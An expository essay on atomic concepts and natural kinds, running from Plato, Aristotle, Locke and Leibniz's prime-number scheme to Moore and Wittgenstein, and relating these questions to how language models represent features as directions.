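# Atomic Concepts, Natural Kinds and the Features of Language Models

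## What it would mean for a concept to be atomic

An atomic concept, or primitive concept, is one that has no simpler concepts as parts. People commonly explain a concept by breaking it into others. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man, and a king is a male monarch. If they could continue until no concept could be broken down further, the remaining concepts would be atomic, and every other concept would be a combination of them. Philosophers have looked for such concepts since Plato, and linguists and psychologists joined them in the twentieth century. Since 2013 the question has also come up about language models, which are computer programs that learn to predict and produce text from very large collections of it, because some researchers who study the insides of these programs believe they can find atomic components there.

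A concept is what a thinker uses to think of a thing or a kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three competing answers to what sort of item a concept is: a mental representation, roughly a symbol in the head; an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things; or an abstract object, the meaning that a word expresses. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations. Writers on the subject put concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words, so KING is the concept and "king" is the English word for it. A French speaker who says "roi" has the concept KING even if they don't know the English word.

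### Taking KING apart

Dictionaries are a handy place to start. Merriam-Webster's *King*, in its version for children, has a male ruler of a country who in most cases inherits the position and keeps it for life. HyperDic's *monarch*, an entry in an online dictionary, spreads much the same content over three steps:

- KING: MALE and MONARCH
- MONARCH: RULER and OF A NATION, usually BY HEREDITARY RIGHT
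- RULER: PERSON and RULES OR COMMANDS

This is a decomposition, an account of how stated operations build a concept out of simpler ones. The operation here is "and". On what philosophers call the classical theory, each part states a condition that a thing has to meet, and anything that meets all of them falls under the concept. The stock example is BACHELOR, which splits into UNMARRIED and MAN. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, a long survey of theories of concepts, go a step further and give NOT MARRIED, MALE and ADULT. (Strictly one has to add HUMAN, or an adult tomcat passes.)

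KING is harder to define than BACHELOR. The first difficulty is that a monarch only "usually" rules by hereditary right. Poland elected its kings for two centuries, so hereditary right can't be a necessary condition. But without it, a monarch is just the ruler of a nation, and every male president who rules one would be a king. The definition needs something else to mark the monarch's special standing. "Royal" is the obvious candidate, but HyperDic defines "royal" as relating to a king or queen, which would make the definition of KING circular.

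One way an analysis can continue is in a circle. Dictionary.com defines *monarch* as "a hereditary sovereign, as a king, queen, or emperor", so explaining *king* in terms of *monarch* leads directly back to *king*. Merriam-Webster defines a monarch as a person who reigns over a kingdom or empire, and it is hard to see how anyone could explain what a kingdom is without mentioning kings or queens.

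The analysis may also stop. Perhaps PERSON or MALE has no parts, and a thinker either has the concept or lacks it. Or the analysis may never end. Ruling might be giving orders that others mostly obey, and an order might be an utterance meant to get somebody to act. Then we need UTTERANCE and ACT, and each new answer brings in new concepts. Branches of the same analysis can also differ, so that the branch for MALE stops while the branch for MONARCH circles.

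A dictionary that defines every word it uses must contain circular definitions, because every word in a definition has its own definition and the dictionary has finitely many words. Whether concepts are in the same position depends on what it is for a concept to have parts. Laurence and Margolis distinguish two models of this that people often leave implicit. On the containment model, a concept literally has other concepts as parts, as a sentence has words, so nobody can think DROPPED THE ACCORDION without ACCORDION occurring in the thought. On the inferential model, a concept is connected to others by dispositions to infer. Someone can think RED without thinking COLOR at that moment, provided they are disposed to conclude that a red thing is coloured.

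Suppose containment is right. Nothing is a proper part of itself, so KING cannot contain MONARCH while MONARCH contains KING. If definitions form a circle, at least one of them fails to report a concept's parts. Concepts also cannot divide into parts forever if they are representations in a finite head, because a representation with infinitely many parts would not fit. Containment and finite heads together therefore imply that some concepts are atomic, meaning that they have no other concepts as parts.

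This argument doesn't show which concepts are atomic. They could be few and very general. But KING itself could also have no parts, in which case "a king is a male monarch" is merely something that nearly everyone who has the concept believes. Conceptual atomism is the view that most concepts expressed by single words are like this. On that view, KING gets its content from a relation to kings, not from its relations to other concepts. The inferential model, by contrast, allows circles, since a thinker can be ready to infer MONARCH from KING, and KING OR QUEEN OR EMPEROR from MONARCH. And if concepts are abstract objects, the point about finite heads doesn't apply to them.

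What makes decomposition attractive in spite of all this is the economy it promises. Take four titles and two distinctions, of sex and of rank:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| **Monarch** | king | queen |
| **Child of a monarch** | prince | princess |

Two yes-or-no distinctions separate four titles, three would separate eight, and twenty would separate more than a million. So a mind or machine with a modest number of atomic concepts could in principle think of an enormous number of things. The table simplifies English usage, since a king's wife is also called a queen and the Prince of Monaco reigns. Other pairs of properties would sort the four titles as well as sex and rank do.

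### Two trees with leaves at opposite ends

People draw two quite different kinds of tree to show hierarchies of concepts. Both have leaves, which has caused a good deal of confusion about where to look for atomic concepts.

In a tree of kinds, or taxonomy, a line means "is a kind of". ANIMAL stands above DOG and DOG above GREYHOUND. A leaf of this tree, a taxonomic leaf, is the most specific class that anyone has bothered to distinguish. In a tree of constituents a line means "has as a part". GREYHOUND now stands at the top. Under it come DOG and whatever distinguishes greyhounds from other dogs, and under DOG come ANIMAL and whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. A leaf of this tree, a compositional leaf, is a part that has no further parts. If we write CANINE for what is special to dogs (a placeholder, since good definitions of a dog are scarce) and RACER for what is special to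 greyhounds, the three concepts line up as follows:

| Concept | Position in the tree of kinds | Constituents |
|---|---|---|
| ANIMAL | top | ANIMAL |
| DOG | middle | ANIMAL, CANINE |
| GREYHOUND | leaf | ANIMAL, CANINE, RACER |

The most specific class in a taxonomy has the longest definition. So if the classical theory is right about how DOG and GREYHOUND get their content, concepts get simpler towards the top of the taxonomy. ANIMAL, at the top, is the candidate for an atom.

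Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole stated the general principle in 1662, in the textbook that became known as the *Port-Royal Logic*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* explains, they gave each general idea a comprehension, the set of attributes essential to it, and an extension, the things to which it applies. The two vary inversely. If we begin with the idea of an equilateral triangle and ignore the equality of its sides, the idea applies to all triangles. If we also ignore the number of sides, it applies to all plane figures. The rule has exceptions, and Leclercq (2020), in *Compréhension et étendue sont-elles inversement proportionnelles ?*, credits the nineteenth-century logician Bernard Bolzano with flagrant counterexamples. We can construct one by adding "living" to "person who speaks every language" to get "person who speaks every living language". The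 new idea has one more part but could apply to more people, because it requires them to speak fewer languages. The rule still holds well enough for ideas that simply combine attributes, such as that of a greyhound.

*Atomism, Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020) examines what would follow if the concept COW had ANIMAL as a constituent. COW's relation to ANIMAL would then be part of what makes it the concept it is, so a toddler who picks out cows without fail but has no general notion of an animal would lack the concept COW. Atomists find this implausible. They hold that COW is the same concept whatever it combines with, as in BROWN COW or DANGEROUS COW, and that a person can have COW without having HERBIVORE, or have both without ever connecting them. An atomist can accept that greyhounds are a kind of dog and dogs a kind of animal, and still deny that the concept GREYHOUND has any constituents.

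### Atomic relative to what

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, asks whether dog is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds. It is better to treat this as a question about which operations one allows for building one concept from others than as a question about dogs.

If "and" is the only operation, GREYHOUND contains DOG. If "or" is the only operation, DOG is instead defined as GREYHOUND or POODLE or TERRIER and so on through the breeds. The breeds are then atomic, and the two kinds of leaf coincide. Similarly, with "or" we can start from KING and QUEEN and define MONARCH, for the purposes of the table, as KING or QUEEN. Without "not", MALE and FEMALE both have to be atomic. With "not", we can define either one as the negation of the other, so only one has to be atomic,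 though logic does not determine which.

The description "male and not a monarch" picks out the prince within the table, but it fits most men outside it. To define PRINCE more generally, we can either add CHILD OF A MONARCH to the stock as one more atom or permit a more powerful operation that puts one concept into a slot in another, so that CHILD OF takes MONARCH and yields the compound. Whether CHILD OF A MONARCH is atomic depends on which of these we do. Similarly, 5 is prime among the whole numbers but factors into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) once we admit the imaginary unit *i*. We therefore learn very little from a claim that a concept is atomic until the person making it lists the permitted operations.

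It also matters what the claim is about, because people apply "atomic" to at least four sorts of thing.

A word is atomic if it has no smaller meaningful parts. "King" is atomic, while "mailman" divides into "mail" and "man". The concept KING may well be complex even though the word "king" is atomic.

A concept can also differ in structure from the property it stands for. "Gold" and "element with atomic number 79" may pick out the same stuff, as Laurence and Margolis remark, but they present it differently. A goldsmith can think about gold for a lifetime without any concept of a proton. So GOLD may be a simple concept even if the property of being gold has structure that took chemists centuries to find.

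The remaining candidate is a state of a language model. Such a state may have no simpler states as components, whether or not it corresponds to a word, concept or property that people would recognise.

### Kinds in the world, features in a model

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is organised, regardless of the interests of the people doing the grouping. Zinc is a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008). A collection of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar is at the other extreme. Culinary vegetables fall between the two, since cooks have good reasons to group them, but those reasons depend on the interests of cooks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the example of "footwear under $100", which reflects somebody's budget. Natural kinds are useful in science because they support prediction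 and explanation. For example, what a chemist learns from one sample of gold applies to the next. Philosophers have competing theories of what makes a grouping natural.

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old. An activation vector is the list of numbers the network holds at one point in this process. Researchers can record these vectors, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats a collection of them from one layer as data to analyse, like images or sounds.

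A list of numbers also gives the position of a point in a space. If a network's activation vector had only two numbers, the point might lie further right when the text is about someone male and further up when it is about a monarch. "King" would then lie up and to the right, and "queen" would lie straight up. Right and up are directions in this space, lines along which the network may encode a property. A direction can also be diagonal, in which case the two numbers encode the property together. In real models the vectors often have thousands of numbers, so no one can draw the space.

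A feature is a property of the input, or a step of the computation, that the model is supposed to represent. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) distinguish a feature, such as how much a text is about cats, from its direction, which is where in the vector space the model puts that information. One text usually has many features. From the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", they expect a good model's vector to reveal that the text concerns tennis, names each of the two players, and reports a decisive win in England. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode features as directions and add them together to form the vector. When Peng and colleagues call a feature atomic, the operation they have in mind is weighted addition with nonnegative weights, which has a rough counterpart to "and" but none to "not"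 or "or".

Psychologists used the word "feature" before language model researchers did. Laurence and Margolis note that in cognitive science it can mean any component of a concept, or only a primitive sensory one. Language models have features in a third sense, so "DOG is a feature" can be true in one sense and false in another.

Discussions of atomic concepts tend to merge two questions. The first is whether there are atomic concepts and, if so, which they are. The second is whether they match anything beyond the thinker who has them, such as a natural kind in the world or a feature in a model. Answering one does not answer the other. WHITE is as good a candidate for an atomic concept as most, but John Stuart Mill pointed out that white things do not form a natural kind. JADE may be simple too, but the name covers two distinct minerals. Zinc would be a natural kind even if every concept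 anyone has had of it were complex. The DeepMind essay mentions that a direction in a model might count the steps in some internal procedure. Such a direction could be as atomic as anything in the network and still correspond to nothing in the text the network is reading.

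## Simple elements from Plato to Leibniz

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (about 369 BC, translated by Harold North Fowler in 1921), Socrates and a young mathematician called Theaetetus try to define knowledge. Theaetetus proposes that it is true belief together with an account of the thing known. Socrates responds with a theory he presents as a dream. On this theory, we and everything else consist of elements, and to give an account of a thing is to say which elements it consists of. An element has no elements of its own, so we can name it but can't give an account of it. We can't even say that it "is", or call it "this", because such words apply to everything and would add something foreign to it. We can therefore perceive elements, but we can know only the complexes they form.

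Scholars disagree about whether the theory concerns things or statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* favours a reading on which it concerns both, with simple objects of experience as the elements of each. (Wittgenstein would quote the passage some 2,300 years later, against a theory of simples he had once held himself.)

### Is SO anything more than S and O?

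Socrates tests the theory on letters and syllables, which suit it well because the Greek words for them also mean "element" and "combination". At first the theory fits. When he asks for an account of SO, the first syllable of his own name, Theaetetus answers "S and O". When he asks for an account of S, Theaetetus can only say that it is a noise, a hissing of the tongue.

Then Socrates asks whether the syllable is the same thing as its letters. If it is, anyone who knows the syllable SO must know S and O, because there is nothing else to know. But according to the theory, nobody can know S or O. This person would know both letters while knowing neither, which Theaetetus calls "monstrous and absurd".

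Suppose instead that the syllable is a single form, which arises from the letters but differs from them. Socrates argues as follows:

1. A thing that has parts is the same as all its parts together.
2. The syllable, on the present supposition, is not the same as its letters together.
3. So the letters are not its parts, and it would be ridiculous to look for any others.
4. So the syllable has no parts.
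5. But a letter had no account precisely because it had no parts. The syllable therefore has no account either.

On either supposition the syllable is exactly as knowable as its letters, which contradicts the theory. Socrates adds that, if anything, experience suggests we know elements better than complexes, since children learning to read begin by telling letters apart and music students begin by telling notes apart.

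Step 1 is the weak one. Socrates supports it with cases in which order makes no difference. Six is the same number whether we add four and two or three, two and one, and an army is the same as the number of its soldiers. But SO and OS have the same letters and are different syllables. Aristotle made this point in the *Metaphysics* (book VII, chapter 17), where he says that a syllable is its letters and something else. This extra thing can't be another letter, or we would have to ask what joins that letter to the first two. Aristotle calls it the form, though for a syllable we could just call it the arrangement.

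This answers the second half of the refutation, since a syllable can now have parts without being a mere list of them. It doesn't answer the first half, because somebody who has no grasp of S learns nothing from hearing that SO is S and O. A defender of the theory could reply that we do grasp S, by hearing it, even though we can't give an account of it. That seems a good reply, but it abandons the claim that elements are unknowable. Socrates's argument is compatible with there being elements, but it requires some way of knowing them other than by an account.

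Socrates also asks how detailed an account must be. The poet Hesiod said that a wagon has a hundred pieces of wood. Most of us would be satisfied with naming the wheels, axle, body, rims and yoke, but on a strict view only a person who can list all hundred pieces knows what a wagon is.

### Genus and difference

Aristotle also gave definitions the form that became standard. A definition states a thing's genus, the broader kind it belongs to, and its difference, which separates it from other members of that genus. One of his examples is the definition of man as a two-footed animal, though later writers settled on "rational animal". KING fits this form, with MONARCH as the genus and MALE as the difference.

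We can then define the genus in the same way. In the version that medieval students learned from the third-century philosopher Porphyry, man is a rational animal, an animal is a living thing that perceives, a living thing is a body that is alive, and a body is a corporeal substance. The procedure stops at SUBSTANCE, which is one of Aristotle's categories. These are the highest genera, so they have no genus above them and can't be defined by genus and difference.

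This gives only limited support to the idea that concepts get simpler towards the top of a taxonomy, because the analysis of MAN leaves five undefined concepts and only SUBSTANCE comes from the top. The other four, RATIONAL, PERCEIVING, LIVING and CORPOREAL, are differences we used in the steps from MAN up to SUBSTANCE. The method doesn't show whether these differences have parts, so we need a different one to find out whether RATIONAL is atomic.

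Aristotle ruled out circular definitions. In the *Topics* (book VI, chapter 4) he requires a definition to use terms that are prior to, and better known than, the term it defines. One definition that breaks this rule, he says, is that the sun is a star that appears by day. Day is the time when the sun is passing overhead, so nobody could understand "day" without already understanding "sun".

### Locke on where definition stops

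In book III, chapter 4 of the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke gave the best-known argument that definition must come to an end. He claims that nobody can define the name of a simple idea. Locke uses "idea" for whatever a mind has before it when it thinks, so his ideas serve as concepts. He argues that if every word had a definition, and every word in that definition had another, we would never reach a place to stop.

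Locke says little more about this regress and turns to an argument about which words can't be defined. To define a word, he says, is to convey its meaning by several other words that aren't synonyms of it. Those words stand for several ideas, and no group of ideas could add up to a simple idea, which is one uniform appearance without parts. A complex idea has parts that a definition can list. Someone who had seen all the colours but never a rainbow could learn the word "rainbow" from a description of the bow's shape and the order of its colours, but someone blind from birth could not. Locke tells of a studious blind man who announced one day that he now understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

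Ideas that can't be defined have to come from experience. The senses give us RED, COLD and SWEET, and "reflection", the mind's awareness of its own workings, gives us ideas such as THINKING and WILLING. To teach RED to someone who lacks it, a teacher can only show them something red and say the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both Aristotle and Locke among those who think we acquire all our concepts by exposure to examples.

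Colours are also hard to define by genus and difference. Red is a kind of colour, so RED ought to consist of COLOUR and a difference. Locke points out that we can't leave anything out of the ideas of red and white to reach an appearance they share. Only redness itself distinguishes red from white. So RED stands below COLOUR in the tree of kinds but doesn't have COLOUR as a part, unlike GREYHOUND, which has DOG as a part.

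The regress argument proves less than it seems to, because it overlooks circular definitions. Locke asked where we would stop, but definitions can go on without end, even in a finite dictionary, by returning to words already used, as "monarch" led back to "king".

Locke needs a further premise to rule out circular definitions, and the example of the blind man suggests that the premise is that definitions are supposed to teach. A learner who knows neither "king" nor "monarch" gets nothing from two definitions that each rely on the other, so they must learn at least one of the words in some other way. This is close to Aristotle's rule that a definition should start from what is better known. With this premise, the argument supports a more modest conclusion, that every learner has some words they didn't learn from definitions. These words needn't be the same for everyone, since one child may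 learn "king" from a picture book and "monarch" from a dictionary, and another child the reverse. They also needn't stand for simple ideas. Children learn "dog" by meeting dogs, and Locke held that ideas of animals are complex.

Leibniz had already challenged the assumption that what we can't define is simple. In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684, put into modern English by Jonathan Bennett in 2004), he agrees that we can't explain red to a blind man. He calls our notion of red confused, meaning that we recognise red things but can't list the marks by which we do it. But he thinks the notion is composite, because red has causes. He compares it to the green we see in a mixture of yellow and blue powder, where we are really sensing only yellow and blue. The argument from causes isn't decisive, since RED, like GOLD, may be a simple concept of something complicated. But Leibniz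 is surely right that we might fail to find a notion's parts because of our own limitations.

### Multiplying concepts

Leibniz hoped to build a language from simple concepts as well as show that they exist. Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz*, which Donald Rutherford and R. Timothy Monroe translated in 2012, traces the project back to his youth. By the age of twenty he was planning to have one sign for each simple concept and combinations of signs for the rest. He expected the simple concepts to be few enough to memorize. Others were designing universal languages at the time, including John Wilkins, an English bishop who sorted all concepts into forty classes with subdivisions. Wilkins's sign for a concept gave its place in this tree of kinds. Leibniz admired the work but wanted signs that showed a concept's constituents.

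In 1678 Leibniz turned to prime numbers, assigning one to each simple concept and giving each complex concept the product of the primes of its parts. Glashoff, in *On Leibniz' Characteristic Numbers*, goes through nine manuscripts of 1679 in which Leibniz tried to use this scheme to turn Aristotle's logic into arithmetic. If ANIMAL is 2 and RATIONAL is 3, then MAN is 2 × 3 = 6. "Every man is an animal" is true because 2 divides 6, while "Every animal is a man" is false because 6 does not divide 2. In general, "every S is P" is true when the number of P divides the number of S. Definition by genus and difference fits this scheme, with the number of the genus as one factor of the number of the species.

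KING works the same way. If MALE is 5 and MONARCH is 7, KING is 35. Both 5 and 7 divide 35, so every king is male and a monarch. But if MONARCH in turn consists of RULER and OF A NATION, its number can't be prime. With 7 for RULER and 17 for OF A NATION, MONARCH becomes 119 and KING becomes 595. So we can't give KING its final number until we have finished analysing every concept in it.

The order of the factors also makes no difference to a product, but order is what distinguishes SO from OS. If CHILD is 19, then 19 × 35 is the number for a king who is a child, such as Louis XIV at four, but it could just as naturally be used for the child of a king. Couturat mentions that Leibniz thought of using multiples of 3, or of some other prime, for words in the genitive. In a single product, however, an extra 3 would show only that some word was in the genitive, not which one, so we still couldn't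 tell a king's child from a child's king.

### Missing or excluded

A king may or may not be tall, but he cannot be female. If TALL is 13 and FEMALE is 11, neither number divides 35, the number for KING, so "every king is tall" and "every king is female" are both false, as they should be. But they are false for the same reason, even though "some king is tall" should be true and "some king is female" should be false.

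Leibniz tried two rules for "some". The first makes "some S is P" true when one of the two concepts' numbers divides the other. That makes "some animal is rational" false, since 2 and 3 don't divide each other, even though man is supposed to be a rational animal. He replaced it with the rule that "some S is P" is true when a multiple of S's number is also a multiple of P's. This is sensible because adding concepts to S gives a narrower kind of S, which may contain P, as RATIONAL ANIMAL contains RATIONAL. But any two whole numbers have a common multiple. For example, 385 is 35 × 11, so the rule makes "some king is female" true. As Glashoff explains, it makes every statement of the form "some S is P" true and every statement of the form "no S is P" false. A single number records what a concept contains but not what it excludes, so we can always multiply in whatever is missing.

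Leibniz's solution was to give each concept two numbers, which he wrote with a plus and a minus. The signs are only labels. The first number covers what the concept contains and the second what it excludes. The two may not share a factor, because the concept would then exclude something it contains, and Leibniz rejects the pair +6 −9 on the ground that 3 divides both. The rules are now:

- "Every S is P" is true when P's first number divides S's first number and P's second divides S's second.
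- "Some S is P" is true when S's first number has no factor in common with P's second, and S's second has none in common with P's first.
- "No S is P" is true when "some S is P" is false.

In one of his own examples WISE is +20 −21 and PIOUS is +10 −3. Since 10 divides 20 and 3 divides 21, every wise person is pious. For kings we can use the following pairs, where a 1 in the last column means that the concept excludes nothing:

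| Concept | Contains | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| MALE | 5 | 11 |
| FEMALE | 11 | 5 |
| MONARCH | 7 | 1 |
| TALL | 13 | 1 |
| KING | 35 | 11 |

"Every king is tall" is still false, because 13 doesn't divide 35. "Some king is tall" is true, because 35 has no factor in common with 1 and 11 has none in common with 13. "Some king is female" is false, because 35 and 5 share the factor 5, and so no king is female. The arithmetic deals only with concepts, so "Some king is tall" means here that the two concepts are compatible. "Some king is three metres tall" would also be true in this sense, even if no such king existed.

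Glashoff credits the logician Jan Łukasiewicz (1951) with showing that the pairs validate exactly the inferences that are valid in Aristotle's logic. The pairs are more awkward as an account of simple concepts. In his 1684 essay, Leibniz describes an indefinable notion as one that we understand through itself. But the pair for MALE includes the prime of FEMALE, so MALE is no longer entirely independent of FEMALE.

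Leibniz could not avoid this by treating FEMALE as NOT MALE, because he never found a number for "not". Negative numbers fail because the product of two negatives is positive, so a concept composed of NOT A and NOT B would have the same number as one composed of A and B. Swapping the two numbers of a pair also fails. If every king is a monarch, then whatever is not a monarch is not a king. Swapping gives +1 −7 for NOT A MONARCH and +11 −35 for NOT A KING, so the inference would require 35 to divide 7, which it does not. The last of the manuscripts breaks off at a calculation of this sort, about men and stones. Glashoff thinks this may be why Leibniz dropped the project, but nobody knows.

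### Whether anyone could find the primes

The arithmetic relies on the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. Concepts would have to behave likewise, each with a single correct analysis into simple ones. They already differ from numbers in one small respect, because a male male monarch is just a king whereas 5 × 5 × 7 is not 35. (Leibniz may have meant to allow each prime only once.)

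A more serious difficulty is that two different analyses can fit the same things. Let TRIANGLE be 2, EQUAL-SIDED 3 and EQUAL-ANGLED 5. Equal-sided triangles then have the number 6 and equal-angled triangles the number 10. These are provably the same triangles, so every equal-sided triangle is equal-angled, but 5 does not divide 6. Leibniz would have to say that 3 and 5 were the wrong numbers and that a complete analysis would reveal the missing factors. That may be so, but then we can't use the arithmetic to find out which concepts are simple, because we need to know that before we can assign the numbers.

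Glashoff observes that Leibniz never raised the question of how to assign numbers in general. The closest he came to a method was a plan of 1678 that Couturat describes. Leibniz would take an existing language, starting with Latin, and replace words with their definitions until he reached terms that he could not break down further. For instance, "the Lord needs these things" becomes the statement that he wants to have them because he can't do something necessary without them. This is a fair paraphrase, but NECESSARY is not obviously simpler than NEED, and someone could easily explain the necessary as what one needs.

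Descartes had foreseen the problem in a letter of 1629. He thought a language based on a list of simple ideas was possible but depended on "the true philosophy", which was one reason he didn't expect to see such a language. Leibniz added a note to his copy of the letter. He agreed that the language depended on the true philosophy, but wrote that it didn't depend on that philosophy being complete, and that the two could improve together.

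Leibniz is more guarded in the essay of 1684. He calls knowledge of a thing adequate when somebody has analysed its notion through to the end. An assayer's knowledge of gold is not adequate, because he can list heaviness, colour and the other marks by which he identifies gold, but not the marks by which he identifies heaviness. An unfinished analysis can also hide a contradiction. "The fastest motion" seems to make sense but contains one, because if a wheel turned with that motion, the end of a spoke extended beyond the rim would move faster still. In the arithmetic of pairs, the two numbers of such a notion would share a factor, but only someone who had the right numbers could detect it.

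Leibniz doesn't know whether humans have any perfectly adequate knowledge, though he thinks our knowledge of numbers comes close. A perfect analysis would take our thoughts back to unanalysable notions, which he identifies with the absolute attributes of God. He declines to say whether people can do this: "I shan't venture to settle the answer to that now." He says we are mostly content to learn from experience that certain notions are possible and to build others from them.

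## Moore, Russell and Wittgenstein on simples, 1903 to 1953

Leibniz never found a way to tell whether a notion is simple, but in 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, he claims that GOOD is simple and that nobody can define it. Like Locke, he holds that we can define only what has parts. We can define a chimaera because it has a lioness's head and body, a goat's head growing out of the middle of its back, and a snake for a tail. YELLOW has no parts, and Moore thinks GOOD has none either.

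### The open question argument

Moore tests any proposed definition of "good" by asking whether the thing it describes is good. Suppose someone defines "good" as "what we desire to desire". We can still sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing, A. If the definition were right, we would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, and Moore thinks nobody who asks the question has anything so complicated in mind.

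The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that if "good" meant "pleasant", then "pleasure is good" would mean no more than "pleasure is pleasure", and anyone who called something pleasant but not good would be contradicting themselves. Neither seems to be true. Even when we know how pleasant a thing is, it remains an open question whether it is good.

Shackel (2021) describes the whole argument as working by exhaustion. GOOD is complex, meaningless or simple. The open questions are supposed to show that it isn't complex, and the fact that we understand them shows that it isn't meaningless.

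The test can also be applied to KING. Whether a male monarch is a king is an open question, since Akihito was a male monarch but was an emperor, not a king. This shows that MALE MONARCH is the wrong definition, but KING may still have parts. In the same way, GOOD might have a definition that Moore never tried. His defenders reply that his case gets stronger with each definition that fails, especially if they all seem to fail because of a general gap between moral and non-moral concepts.

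Even then, GOOD could have a definition in moral terms. Henry Sidgwick, an older Cambridge philosopher, had defined the good as what one ought to desire. In 1903 Moore instead defined what we ought to do as whatever will produce the most good. The following year Bertrand Russell used Moore's own test against this definition, arguing that when we say we ought to do what will produce the most good, we don't just mean that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. Moore gave up the definition. In an unfinished preface to a second edition, he also allowed that the essentials of his position would survive if Sidgwick's definition were right, in which case GOOD would not be atomic.

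A further objection comes from the paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford stated in 1942. If an analysis is correct, it has the same content as the concept it analyses, so it seems unable to tell us anything. Yet some correct analyses are informative. A child may recognise circles for years before learning that every point on a circle is the same distance from its centre, and may at first doubt that this is true of all circles. So people can use a concept without noticing everything in it, and a question about a correct analysis can seem open to them. Perhaps GOOD is complex and we have not yet noticed its parts.

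The usual reply is that a correct analysis stops seeming open once we have thought it through. After some practice with compasses, nobody can imagine a circle whose points aren't all the same distance from its centre. But people who are convinced that only pleasure is good can still see how someone might dispute it. This reply is reasonable against definitions that philosophers have long considered, but it can't rule out a definition nobody has thought of yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have reached no consensus on Moore's argument more than a century later.

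### Logical atomism

Moore's test deals with one definition at a time. Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein held that analysis in general has to end in simples. Russell introduced the name "logical atomism" in a lecture of 1911, and he called the atoms logical because we are supposed to reach them by logical analysis, not by physics. He credited many of the ideas in his 1918 lectures on the subject to Wittgenstein, his former pupil, whose own version appeared in 1921 as the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism* (2004) sets out its main theses, which concern propositions, roughly statements that can be true or false:

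- Every proposition has exactly one final analysis, which shows it to be a truth-function of elementary propositions. This means that the truth or falsity of the elementary propositions settles whether it is true, as the truth of "A and B" depends only on A and on B.
- An elementary proposition consists entirely of names, and it asserts that the objects they name are combined in a certain way.
- These objects are simple.
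- Elementary propositions are independent. Whether one is true never settles whether another is.

Wittgenstein sketched a rule of analysis that replaces a statement about a complex thing with statements about its parts and a statement that the parts are suitably joined. To take an example he used much later, "the broom is in the corner" becomes "the stick is in the corner, the brush is in the corner, and the brush is fixed to the stick". The rule doesn't work for some statements, such as "the broom weighs exactly four pounds", because the stick weighs less than the whole broom.

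Wittgenstein thought it obvious that analysis comes to an end. On his view a defined sign gets its meaning from the signs that define it, so a proposition with an endless analysis would never acquire a meaning. Unlike Locke's premise, this one also rules out circular definitions. If "king" got all its meaning from "monarch" and "monarch" got all its meaning from "king", neither word would mean anything. But the argument doesn't show how soon analysis ends, so it doesn't rule out that "king" is already a name, a sign that can't be analysed further.

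A second argument is meant to show that names refer to simple things. The *Tractatus* states it in two sentences. The encyclopedia's reconstruction goes roughly as follows, with the broom added as an illustration:

1. Suppose that everything that exists might not have existed.
2. Then the things named in a fully analysed proposition might not have existed either. If "Broom" were such a name, it would refer to nothing in a situation where nobody had fixed the brush to the stick.
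3. In that situation "Broom is in the corner" would be neither true nor false. So whether it had a truth value would depend on whether another proposition was true, namely that the brush is fixed to the stick.
4. But a proposition with a definite sense is true or false in every possible situation. So no proposition would have a definite sense.
5. We do manage to say things with a definite sense. So some things exist in every possible situation.
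6. A thing with parts might not have existed, because its parts might never have come together. So the things that exist in every possible situation have no parts.

Steps 3 and 4 are both doubtful. Step 3 is doubtful because we can use the name "Socrates" to describe a situation in which he was never born, and it seems natural to call "Socrates taught Plato" simply false of that situation. Step 4 is doubtful because "the broom is near the corner" makes sense even though there are places where the broom would be neither clearly near the corner nor clearly not near it. Wittgenstein later accepted that a vague sentence can have a sense.

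Wittgenstein also never gave an example of a simple object. In his notebooks of 1915 he considered patches in the visual field too small to have noticeable parts. Years later Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher and friend, asked him whether he had settled on an example. He replied that as a logician it hadn't been his business to decide which things were simple. He expected analysis to reveal them, but he had no adequate way to tell when an analysis was complete.

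### Red and green at the same point

Independence matters to the *Tractatus* because of its account of possibility. Two independent propositions can be true or false in four combinations, three in eight, and *n* in 2ⁿ. Wittgenstein identified these combinations with the ways the world could be, so nothing is impossible except what logic alone rules out.

The propositions "this point is red" and "this point is green", said of the same point in the visual field at the same time, can't both be true. This rules out one of the four combinations of truth values, so the propositions aren't independent and can't both be elementary. There is no reason to prefer one to the other, so neither is elementary. The same goes for temperature, mass, position, pitch, and anything else that comes in degrees or has only one value at a time. Leibniz had met a similar difficulty when he had to build the prime for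 FEMALE into the number pair for MALE.

Wittgenstein saw this problem before he published. Andrew Lugg's *Wittgenstein on Colour Exclusion* (2015) quotes a notebook entry in which Wittgenstein wrote that if two propositions appear to be elementary but contradict each other, as in "A is red and A is green", the appearance is deceptive. The *Tractatus* therefore has to treat RED, a standard example of a simple concept since Locke, as needing further analysis. It says that the "logical structure of colour" excludes two colours in one place, and that physics contains a similar contradiction. A particle can't have two velocities at once, so it can't be in two places at once, so particles in different places at the same time can't be the same particle.

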